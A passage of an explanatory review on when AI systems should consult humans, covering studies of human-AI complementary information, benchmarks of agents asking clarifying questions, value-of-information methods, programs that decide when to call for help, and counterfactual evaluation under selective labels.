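A made-up example shows what these shares mean. If half the videos are fake, someone with no information does best by always answering 50%, for a payoff of 0.75. If all the recorded information together would raise the payoff to 0.85, the possible information value is the difference, 0.10. The AI's predictions would then be worth 0.065 (65% of it) and the unaided human decisions 0.015 (15%). The AI also classified about 65% of videos correctly on separate data, but the two 65% figures are unrelated.

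Seeing the AI's predictions roughly doubled the information in participants' decisions. But those decisions still contained less than half as much information as the predictions alone, which participants could have copied. They must have lost much of the AI's information by overruling its predictions or adjusting them badly.

The shares don't show how much people knew that the AI didn't, because the 15% could lie entirely within the AI's 65% or entirely outside it. But people and the AI seem to have relied on partly different information, so a person might still have information to add. Knowing whether a face in a video flickered would improve people's decisions more than the AI's, which suggests that the AI already made good use of flickering. Knowing whether a video showed someone with dark skin would improve the AI's predictions more than people's.

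Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence from chest X-rays. They compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports as predictors of abnormal results on two blood tests. The reports added information to the predictions of all five models, and each model added information to the reports. An AI reading these X-rays could therefore benefit from consulting a radiologist if it combined the two sources well.

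The total possible value depends on what somebody recorded, so it excludes any clue in a video that neither the participants nor the AI used and that none of the seven features covered. What counts as 65% of that value might be a much smaller share of everything a careful viewer could discover.

### Does complementary information lead to better decisions?

Real decision-makers may gain much less than the ideal one. To examine this, Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with advice from one of two AIs. The AIs had similar average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. One AI used two features that participants saw only under meaningless names, so its advice could give them more new information.

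The better-informed AI had more than twice as much to add to the participants' guesses as the other AI, but it was only slightly more helpful. It would have reduced the average error of an ideal decision-maker who already had those guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI. The participants reduced their errors by 6.2 points with the better-informed AI and 6.0 with the other. Their reductions were larger than the ideal decision-maker's because the ideal decision-maker would already have corrected the guesses for systematic mistakes.

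The difference grew when the display highlighted the features behind the AI's complementary information. Participants then reduced their errors by 6.9 points with the better-informed AI and 5.3 with the other. This suggests that people use new information better when they can see what is new. However, Guo and colleagues built one AI to have more information than the participants, and advice about house prices may be easier to use than advice about a patient.

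When the AI asks a person questions, its designer can train it on past cases to weigh the answers. That may be easier than teaching hundreds of people to weigh an AI's advice, but it requires records of people's answers.

### Asking about one part of a case

An AI may need a person's opinion on only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study how to choose that part. In their main example, an AI scores a scientific paper on aspects such as originality and rigour, and a human reviewer can replace a few of these scores with their own. A model then combines all the scores to predict the paper's overall rating.

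If the overall rating is a weighted sum of the aspect scores, the value of asking about one aspect is

value = weight² × variance left unexplained by the AI

The weight is how strongly the aspect affects the overall rating. The unexplained variance is how much the human's score varies around the best guess based on the AI's scores. If the human isn't asked, the prediction is off by the weight multiplied by the error in that guess. Squaring and averaging this gives the formula, so the value is the expected reduction in squared error.

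Suppose rigour has a weight of 2 and an unexplained variance of 0.2. Asking about it is worth 2² × 0.2 = 0.8. Clarity has a weight of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 2, so asking about it is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. Clarity has ten times the unexplained variance, but asking about rigour is still more useful because rigour matters more to the result.

If the unexplained parts of the two scores are independent, asking about both is worth 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If they are related, one answer partly reveals the other, so the value of asking about both is no longer the sum. The system then has to compare whole sets of questions. Ten aspects give only 1,024 possible sets, but each extra aspect doubles the number.

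Tan and colleagues tested this by predicting the average reviewer score of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The language model GPT-5-mini was off by 1.91 points on average when asked for an overall score. Training a model to predict the reviewers' scores from GPT-5-mini's ratings of ten aspects of each paper reduced the error to about 0.7. Adding the human score for one well-chosen aspect reduced it to below 0.55.

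Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how the AI's ratings related to the reviewers' scores, which required past human reviews but no new human judgments. Adding human scores for the paper itself improved predictions further, but the gains shrank quickly. With two or three human aspect scores, predictions using the GPT models' ratings were about as accurate as those from a model that had all ten human scores and no AI ratings. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings were less accurate, reaching that accuracy took four or five human scores.

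Choosing aspects by weight alone, or by where the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most, did worse than estimating the value of each question. For one type of prediction model using GPT-5-mini's ratings, choosing by weight alone gave an average error of 0.596, compared with 0.523 for the best set under the linear formula.

Choosing different aspects for each paper gave an error of 0.544, slightly worse than asking about the same aspects every time. Tan and colleagues attribute this to limited data, since estimating the value of a question separately for each paper adds more error than tailoring the questions removes. Even a few thousand past cases may be too few to decide case by case when to ask.

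Tan and colleagues had language models extract the aspect scores from complete reviews, so no reviewer in this test answered an individual question. A reviewer who disliked a paper may have criticised every aspect of it, so the extracted score for rigour could predict the overall rating partly because both came from the same review. In practice, a reviewer might also have to read most of the paper to answer one question about it, so asking about a fifth of the aspects wouldn't necessarily save four fifths of the work.

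The test also treats the reviewers' scores as the truth, so it measures how well the system reproduces reviewers' opinions, not how well it identifies good papers. If every reviewer overlooked a fatal error in a paper, a system that predicted their high scores would count as accurate. Asking the reviewers more questions would only make the system more confident in the wrong rating.

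## Can AI agents tell when they need help?

Many AI agents run on language models. They book travel, repair software or query databases for a user, and can stop at any point to ask a question. The model usually decides when to ask. Researchers test its judgement by hiding something the agent needs and seeing whether it asks.

### Noticing what is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses coding and database tasks that leading models could usually complete before trained annotators added three to five gaps to each. One request is for the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones. An agent must resolve every gap to pass a task, and the annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing.

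*Recall* is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
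| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

These models, which already have successors, could do most of the work but often failed to ask for what they needed. Good judgement on one type of task didn't carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks but only 35% in coding tasks, where about three quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

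The pass rates make the problem look somewhat worse than the recall figures do. If an agent finds each gap 61% of the time and the finds are independent, it will find all four in a task only about 14% of the time. The agent's questions were also answered more strictly than most colleagues would answer them. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, replied "irrelevant question" unless the agent had asked about one of the planted gaps, while a person might have guessed what the agent meant by a vague question.

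Agents found many of the gaps only after they had started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written request for each database task without database access, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A system that decides whether to ask only at the start would miss most of these gaps.

### What each question adds

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from asking the user for missing information. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each task and ran agents on the incomplete versions. In some versions every run failed, in others the results varied, and in others the agents reliably worked out what was missing. A language model that could see the original request played the user.

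The results below are for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to use a range of software tools. *Gain per question* is the rise in the pass rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions the agent asked.

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Passed without asking | Passed with asking | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
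| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% or 77% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |

(Pu and colleagues give two figures for Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate with asking. The lower one fits its gain per question.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly six questions for each extra task it passed, and GPT-5.2 asked roughly 14. At least some of GPT-5.2's questions were unnecessary, because it asked questions in 97% of runs even though agents could work out the missing information in 20 of the 100 tasks.

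A high gain per question can also mean that an agent asks too little. On a set of simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its pass rate rose by less than five points. To decide whether an agent should ask one more question, a designer needs to know how much that question would add, which an average over the questions already asked doesn't show.

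Another experiment by Pu and colleagues gives a rough idea. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was and measured the share of intermediate goals it reached.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
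| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per additional question. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time. These are separate runs, so chance may account for some of the differences.

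How often the agent asked questions depended on both how much it needed the missing information and how busy the user was. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the information was essential and the user was waiting to help, and 0.22 when it could work out the information and the user was busy. So agents can tell to some extent when help matters, but this ability varies a lot between models and tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and passed no more tasks than it had without asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%.

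*Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports the same unpredictability in how sure models must be before they act alone. This threshold differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between a small and a large model in the Qwen3.5 family. Telling the models the costs of errors and human review and giving them more time to reason made their decisions nearly optimal. However, the tasks were yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and both costs are usually unknown when an agent is halfway through repairing a program.

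### Calculating whether to ask

Instead of leaving the decision to the model's judgement, a designer can have the agent calculate the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this with a language model supplying the probabilities. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to London:

1. The agent starts from a list of things the user might want, such as the cheapest flight or a direct one.
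2. The language model gives each possibility a probability, say 60% for cheapest and 40% for direct.
3. It writes several questions with a limited set of answers, such as "Do you mind changing planes?"
4. For each question, it predicts how a user with each preference would reply. Combining these predictions with the probabilities from step 2 gives the chance of each answer.
5. It works out each question's expected gain in the same way as the vehicle at the bridge, with the language model estimating the probabilities again for each possible answer.
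6. If the best question's expected gain is larger than the cost of asking, the agent asks it, hears the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it books.

Say the right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one 4. If the cheapest flight has a 0.6 chance of being right, booking it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. A question that identified the right flight would add 2.4. If the wrong flight were worth 9, the same question would add only 0.4.

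Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, in four domains:

- identifying an animal from a list of 100 through yes-or-no questions, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points
- choosing the flight a user would prefer, given five of that user's earlier choices
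- shopping online after the researchers had removed details from the request

Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to stop, or kept asking until their confidence reached a threshold. They report that their method, without any tuning, matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In their detailed results, at least one alternative scored higher in five conditions, though two of those gaps were 0.02 points or less.

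The main example combines the animal and medical tasks, and GPT-4.1 loses 0.01 points for each question it asks. The method scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. These scores match the published accuracy figures if each score covers ten animals and one patient, with a maximum of 20 points before deductions for asking.

| How GPT-4.1 decided when to stop asking | Animals identified | Conditions diagnosed | Questions per animal | Questions per patient | Score |
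|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 |
| Value of information | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 |
| Fixed number | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 |

The agent that always asked the maximum number of questions did slightly better than the method, because the penalty for each question was close to zero. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 9.07 and the best fixed number of questions scored 8.30. The method is most useful when the penalty is large enough that the agent has to limit its questions.

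Two games show why estimating the value of another question can work better than a confidence threshold. In one, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that a patient had irritable bowel syndrome, but it was wrong. It estimated that another question was worth 0.70 points, far more than the 0.05-point penalty for asking, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis after 13 questions. In the animal game, it was only 55% confident after eight questions, but with a single point at stake, another question was worth no more than the penalty. It stopped and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent that waited for 90% confidence would have stopped too early with the patient and asked nine more questions about the alpaca.

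The method did badly when the penalty for asking a question was very high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that estimated the gains correctly would, on average, do at least as well as one that never asked, so this agent must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for medical conditions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when a weaker model should hand a task to a stronger one, also proves a bound on losses that depends on calibration.

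Dong and colleagues report no live participants. They chose a single penalty that applied to every question, and the agent worked from a fixed list of possible actions. If a real user wants something that isn't on the list, even a perfect calculation can't find the right question.

### Learning from the calls an agent makes

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, don't rely on the agent's own probabilities. They add a separate program that decides when the agent should get help and corrects itself using the results. Help, which they call *support*, can come from a person, a database or another model. They define

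value of support = P(help would materially improve the output | the task and the agent's own answer)

missed-support error = helpful cases in which the agent acted alone / all helpful cases

When a task has a right answer, a case counts as helpful, or "rescued", if the agent would be wrong alone and right with help. The aim is to call for help as rarely as possible while keeping the missed-support error below a chosen limit.

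Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask for help whenever the value of support is above a threshold. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, 100 address changes and 100 password resets, and help would improve 60 of the refunds, 20 of the address changes and 5 of the password resets. To miss no more than 10% of these 85 helpful cases, the agent should ask about all the refunds, about 83 of the address changes and none of the password resets. Asking about a password reset instead of a refund would use the same amount of help but catch fewer mistakes.

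Nobody knows the true value of support in advance, so the program gives each task a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate, and adjusts the threshold as it goes:

1. If the score is at or above the threshold, the agent gets help.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the agent still gets help with a small probability, such as 10%. Without these random calls, the program would never discover that some low-scoring tasks needed help.
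3. After a call, the program compares the agent's answers with and without help.
4. If help didn't improve the answer, the threshold stays where it is. If it did, then

new threshold = old threshold − (step size / probability of calling) × (probability of acting alone − target error)

Suppose the step size is 0.05, the random-call rate is 10% and the target error is 20%. When a task scores above the threshold, the agent calls for help with probability 1, and if the help improves the task, the threshold rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. When a random call reveals that a low-scoring task needed help, the threshold falls by (0.05 / 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35. The fall is much larger because the agent will have missed about nine similar cases for each one that a random call catches.

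These changes cancel out at the target. Suppose that out of 45 helpful cases, 35 score above the threshold and 10 below it. The 35 raise the threshold by 0.35 in total. Random calls catch one of the other 10 on average, which lowers the threshold by 0.35. The agent misses the remaining nine, or 20% of the 45.

### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the missed-support error over a run will be no higher than the target plus a margin. The proof makes no assumptions about the tasks, which can change over time, because the only randomness it relies on comes from the program's own random calls. For N helpful cases, step size η, random-call rate μ and failure probability δ, the margin is

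(1 + 2η/μ) / (ηN) + √(8 log(4/δ) / (μN)) + 4 log(4/δ) / (3μN)

The margin shrinks slowly. With the settings above and 95% probability, it is about 69 percentage points after 1,000 helpful cases, so with a target of 20%, the proof guarantees only that the error is below 89%. After 100,000 helpful cases, the margin is about 6 points. In the experiments, the error settled close to the target in every test, so the program can do much better than the proof guarantees.

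The guarantee also covers only the average error over a run, not the risk in any one case. Suppose a medical agent sees 1,000 patients for whom help would improve the diagnosis, and it fails to call for help with 200 of them. That meets a 20% target even if most of the 200 have the same rare disease, which the program always scores too low, and each patient with that disease has only a 10% chance of a call. The error rate also counts a missed cold the same as a missed cancer.

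The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the program then asks for help more often. If the scores carry no information, it must ask for help on about 80% of all cases to catch 80% of those where help makes a difference. With good scores, it can reach the same target while asking far less often, because it asks mostly about the cases where help matters.

### Agents against the overseeing program

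Kiyani and colleagues compared their program with agents that decided for themselves when to get help. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all old models by now, on four tasks. For medical diagnosis, the help was extra patient information from a dataset. For questions about tables, it was a database query. For household planning, it was a recorded description of the home, standing in for a resident. For competition mathematics, it was hints from a DeepSeek model. The table shows how the agents did on diagnosis and mathematics without the program.

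| Agent | Cases where help would improve the answer | Cases where the agent asked | Helpful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosis* | | | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% |
| *Mathematics* | | | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 53.4% | 36.9% |

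Gemini 2.5 Flash requested help on nearly two thirds of the mathematics problems, although help would have corrected its answer on only 4.2% of all the problems. About one request in 18 was useful. Qwen-2.5-7B requested help much less often, and did not request it on most of the problems where a hint would have helped.

Kiyani and colleagues then set the program's target rate of missed cases to match each agent's own and compared how often the program and the agent asked for help. Some versions of the program learned a score from a numerical summary of the task's text. The best of these asked less often than the agent in all 12 combinations of model and task. Versions that also used the agent's stated confidence asked less often in 11 of the 12.

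Using stated confidence alone was unreliable, and sometimes led to more calls than the agent would have made by itself. In the mathematics test, Kiyani and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how likely an expert's answers were to lead it to a different, correct solution. Its replies were nearly the same whether or not help made a difference. An agent's uncertainty doesn't measure the benefit of help, and the agent may not be able to estimate that benefit even when asked about it directly.

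The comparison shows that a program can get the same results with fewer calls, but those results were often poor. The targets ranged from missing 10.8% to 71.4% of the helpful cases. A hospital would probably want a much stricter limit, and the comparison doesn't show how many calls that would take.

The method also ignores the harm that help can do. With help, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on diagnosis fell slightly, from 37.4% to 36.9%. Help corrected the answer in 10.6% of cases, so it must have made a correct answer wrong in about 11.1%. The program treats those harmed cases like ones where help changed nothing, so it would keep requesting help that did no good overall.

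In these tests, the program could check whether help had improved an answer because the researchers had the correct solutions. An agent at work often doesn't have them. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that when the helper is reliable, the program could count any change in the answer as an improvement. But a change can also make an answer worse, and by this measure a helper who often talked the agent out of correct answers would look very valuable.

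### Training an agent to ask

Training can also improve when an agent asks and what it says. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to sit between an agent and its user. Each time the agent uses a tool, the small model can ask the user a question or do nothing. Its reward for asking is

log P(user's true goal | conversation, question and answer) − log P(user's true goal | conversation)

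averaged over the words or word fragments that make up the goal. A question earns a positive reward if the answer makes the true goal more probable and a negative one if it makes it less probable. Doing nothing earns zero, so the model learns to ask only when it expects a useful answer. A simulated user gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking vague ones.

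Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five agents built on Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models, on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and all five agents improved. The model asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate fell to 23.0%.

These gains are small, but in at least one case they were close to the maximum possible. The agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions, 17.8% when the trained model asked questions, and only 18% when it had the user's full goal from the start. Even perfect answers from the user therefore couldn't have prevented most of its failures.

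As with Active Sampling, the reward favours reducing uncertainty over improving the result. If a user wants a blue suitcase delivered by Friday, learning the colour may earn as much reward as learning the deadline, even if the shop sells only blue suitcases.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for identifying missing information and penalising irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one type of task helped with the other. This method and Deng and colleagues' both require a designer who already knows what the agent is missing. Companies can create training tasks by deliberately deleting information, but the gaps in real requests may be different.

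### Real users

The simulated users in these experiments replied at once, knew what they wanted and never tired of questions. Real users may reply hours later or misunderstand the question, and some don't know what they want until they see a first attempt. Others might volunteer something the agent would never have asked about. So the experiments could overestimate or underestimate the value of asking, and they provide little evidence of how much asking delays the work or tires the user.

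Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. The Greek Courier's repost of the paper includes figures for Anthropic's own staff. From August to December, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people stepped in less partly because the agent needed less help, not just because they had stopped paying attention. But Anthropic's staff may be unusually good at using its products.

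Experienced users of Claude Code let it work longer without approving each step, but they interrupt it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A blog summary of the same research, AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it.

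Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, has published early figures for a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Users were interrupted in only about 7% of conversations in this mode, because the agent could usually find a safer way to continue. These interruptions come from blocked actions, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent noticed it was missing information.

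Developers can count questions and interruptions automatically, but the counts don't show which questions improved the work. If an agent makes a wrong assumption and the user doesn't notice, the session looks the same in these counts as one where the agent needed no help.

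## How can one check a prediction about help that was never given?

Suppose a delivery robot decides not to call its operator at a road crossing and gets stuck. Nobody can see whether the operator would have got it across. In each case, researchers observe either the outcome without help (Y0) or the outcome with help (Y1), never both, so a single case can't confirm or refute a prediction that a person would change the outcome. Researchers can test such predictions over many cases, but every method relies on an assumption.

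### When a decision hides the outcome

Some decisions make the problem worse by hiding the outcome they were meant to influence. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear in court, so a judge who jails someone never learns whether that person would have turned up. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. The "labels" are recorded outcomes, and they are selective because earlier decisions determined which ones exist. If 10% of released defendants miss court, the jailed ones might have missed it at a higher rate if released, since judges presumably jailed the people they considered riskier.

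Even a recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites research in which a badly chosen outcome measure led to racial disparities in access to health resources.

An AI that calls a person only where it expects them to help creates a similar gap in its own records, because it gets no evidence about cases where it underestimates them and doesn't call. Suppose a robot estimates that its operator improves the result in 30% of flooded tunnels and 1% of dusty ones, and it calls whenever the estimate is above 10%. The true figures are 5% and 25%. The robot calls from flooded tunnels until the results bring its estimate below 10%, and then it stops. It never calls from dusty tunnels, so its estimate for them stays at 1% however many missions it completes.

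### Collecting both answers

The most direct check is to have the AI and the person answer the same question and compare both answers with the truth, as in the study of retinal photographs. In a working system, the AI can record what it would do alone before each call for help. People can also answer a sample of the questions that the AI handles alone, preferably without knowing that their answers won't affect the decision.

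Recording both the human's answer and the AI's works if the correct answer can be learned whichever one is used, and if people take as much care over answers that have no effect as over those that do. Grading photographs meets the first condition, because the truth about a photograph doesn't depend on who grades it. When a defendant is jailed, however, the judge's and the algorithm's opinions don't reveal what that person would have done if released. Similarly, a robot at a junction can record two opinions about which way to go, but it can take only one route, so the outcome of the other is unknown.

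### Calling at random

Suppose an AI would handle 1,000 cases alone. Its designer records the AI's answers, then sends 50 randomly chosen cases to a person. The person improves the result in 4 of them, so an estimated 8% of cases would benefit from help. Because the sample is only 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 19%, or roughly 30 to 190 of the 1,000 cases.

Rare benefits are much harder to detect. If only 1 case in 1,000 would benefit, 50 random calls will find none about 95% of the time, since 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. The designer would need about 3,000 random calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nor does finding none in 50 calls establish that the person is useless, because that could happen even if 5% of cases would benefit. The need for so many calls is a serious weakness if the person is there mainly to prevent rare disasters.

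The designer can make better use of the calls by sampling risky cases more often. If the AI calls at random in one tenth of risky cases and one hundredth of ordinary ones, each improvement counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. Kiyani and colleagues' program uses similar weighting for its random calls. The weighting works only if every case has some chance of a call. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the equivalent condition, that every individual has some chance of entering the data, as a common assumption in work on biased samples.

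The estimate is much less informative if the AI's answer isn't recorded beforehand. Suppose the designer knows only the final results, and 45 of the 50 cases with a call succeed (90%), compared with 779 of the other 950 (82%). The estimated benefit is again 8 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the person may have added nothing. Like the averages in Mueller and Pearl's imagined drug trial, the 8 points also don't show how many cases the person spoiled.

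Random calls can also distort the comparison. If they keep the operator busy, robots that need help may have to wait, and some cases without a random call will go worse than they would have.

### Comparing similar cases

Past records may allow a comparison without any new calls for human help. The researcher finds similar cases, some with a call and some without, and compares their outcomes. This assumes that nothing missing from the records affected both the decision to call and the outcome.

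In a made-up example, supervisors watch robots by video and step in more often when they see smoke, which the robots' logs don't record.

| Tunnels | Supervisor stepped in | Success with supervisor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with smoke | 80 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 without smoke | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| All 200 | 100 | 59% | 78% |

The supervisors help in both kinds of tunnel. Stepping in everywhere would raise the success rate by an average of 12.5 points compared with never stepping in. But someone with only the logs will see just the bottom row and conclude that supervisors lower the success rate by 19 points.

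*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns of the same danger in courts and banks. Judges deciding on release, and applicants deciding whether to accept a loan, probably act on private information that the records don't fully capture. Ignoring that information makes evaluations of an algorithm misleading.

Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. The lenient judge's records then show what happened after release to some people whom the strict judge would have jailed. They contain no such outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail.

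When the missing outcomes can't be recovered, a researcher can still calculate the best and worst results that fit the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives these bounds for cases where the judge may know more than the algorithm. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing, and that similar cases always had some chance of being observed.

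### Simulating the other choice

A simulator can rerun the same situation with and without the person, as the replay experiments on failed agents did with replacement actions. The results are only as accurate as the simulated world and person. For example, if the simulated operator never misreads a camera image, the benefit of calling the operator will look too large.

Simulating a situation 100 times with help and 100 times without measures the average effect of help. It doesn't show what would have happened on one particular occasion, such as when a gust of wind pushed a robot off course. Finding that out requires rerunning the simulation with the same gust and changing only whether the robot gets help.

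### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* does this by treating each event as the result of its known causes plus some hidden chance factors. A robot's position might depend on its last move and the wind. To estimate what would have happened with a different choice, the researcher:

1. works out which values of the hidden factors are consistent with what happened
2. changes the choice in the model
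3. recalculates the outcome with the same hidden factors.

Such a prediction is hard to check because different models can fit the same data perfectly and still give different answers for individual cases. Suppose an AI succeeds 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a person. The table shows three models that match both figures.

| Assumption | Rescued | Spoiled | Share of the AI's failures that a person would have rescued |
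|---|---|---|---|
| People never spoil a success | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 32% | 12% | 80% |
| People rescue every failure | 40% | 20% | 100% |

After a failure, the chance that a call would have prevented it could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Even an unlimited number of random calls couldn't narrow this range if each case revealed only one outcome.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the problem also arises with more than two possible outcomes. In its example, one action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. For another action, the probabilities are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. When the first action has led to outcome 2, one model implies that the other action would have led to outcome 3, while another model that fits equally well implies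 outcome 4.

Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability* to rule out the stranger answers. Under this condition, a different action can switch the outcome to another one only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the outcome that occurred. Here the probability of outcome 2 stays the same and that of outcome 3 falls, so a switch from 2 to 3 is impossible. Outcome 4 becomes 2.5 times as likely, so a switch from 2 to 4 is allowed.

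This assumption is intuitive, but no data can test it. When there are only two possible outcomes, it implies that if people raise the success rate on average, they never turn a success into a failure. That may be reasonable for some medicines, but it is a poor assumption about human operators, who sometimes replace a right choice with a wrong one.

Oberst and Sontag tried their method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program that knew how the simulator worked acted as the physician and treated 1,000 patients. The researchers then removed glucose levels and diabetes from the records and trained a second treatment program on what remained. Three methods of estimating its performance from the records, including their own, gave it a higher score than the simulated physician, but it did worse when they ran it in the simulator.

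Their method was more useful for finding cases to investigate. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died under the physician's care but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new program. For one of these patients, the new program would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose. A doctor with the full chart could have spotted the mistake.

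### When the AI's choice changes the person's

Counterfactuals become harder to interpret when an AI and a person react to each other. Suppose an AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it and the patient dies. According to a model, the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. E might be the better treatment, or the recommendation might have alarmed the clinician into overriding the AI and choosing a different treatment that worked.

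Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, isolate the clinician's part in the outcome by combining two versions of events. They work out what the clinician would have done, at this step and every later one, if the AI had recommended E. Then they replay the case with the AI's original recommendations but the clinician's actions from the E version. If the patient survives in the replay, the change in the clinician's behaviour would have been enough to save them.

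They tested this on a version of the sepsis simulator in which an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a simulated clinician can override it. For patients who had died, they selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 80 percentage points. With the clinician's trust in the AI set to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 75 percentage points through the clinician alone, so crediting the AI's recommendation with the whole improvement would often be misleading.

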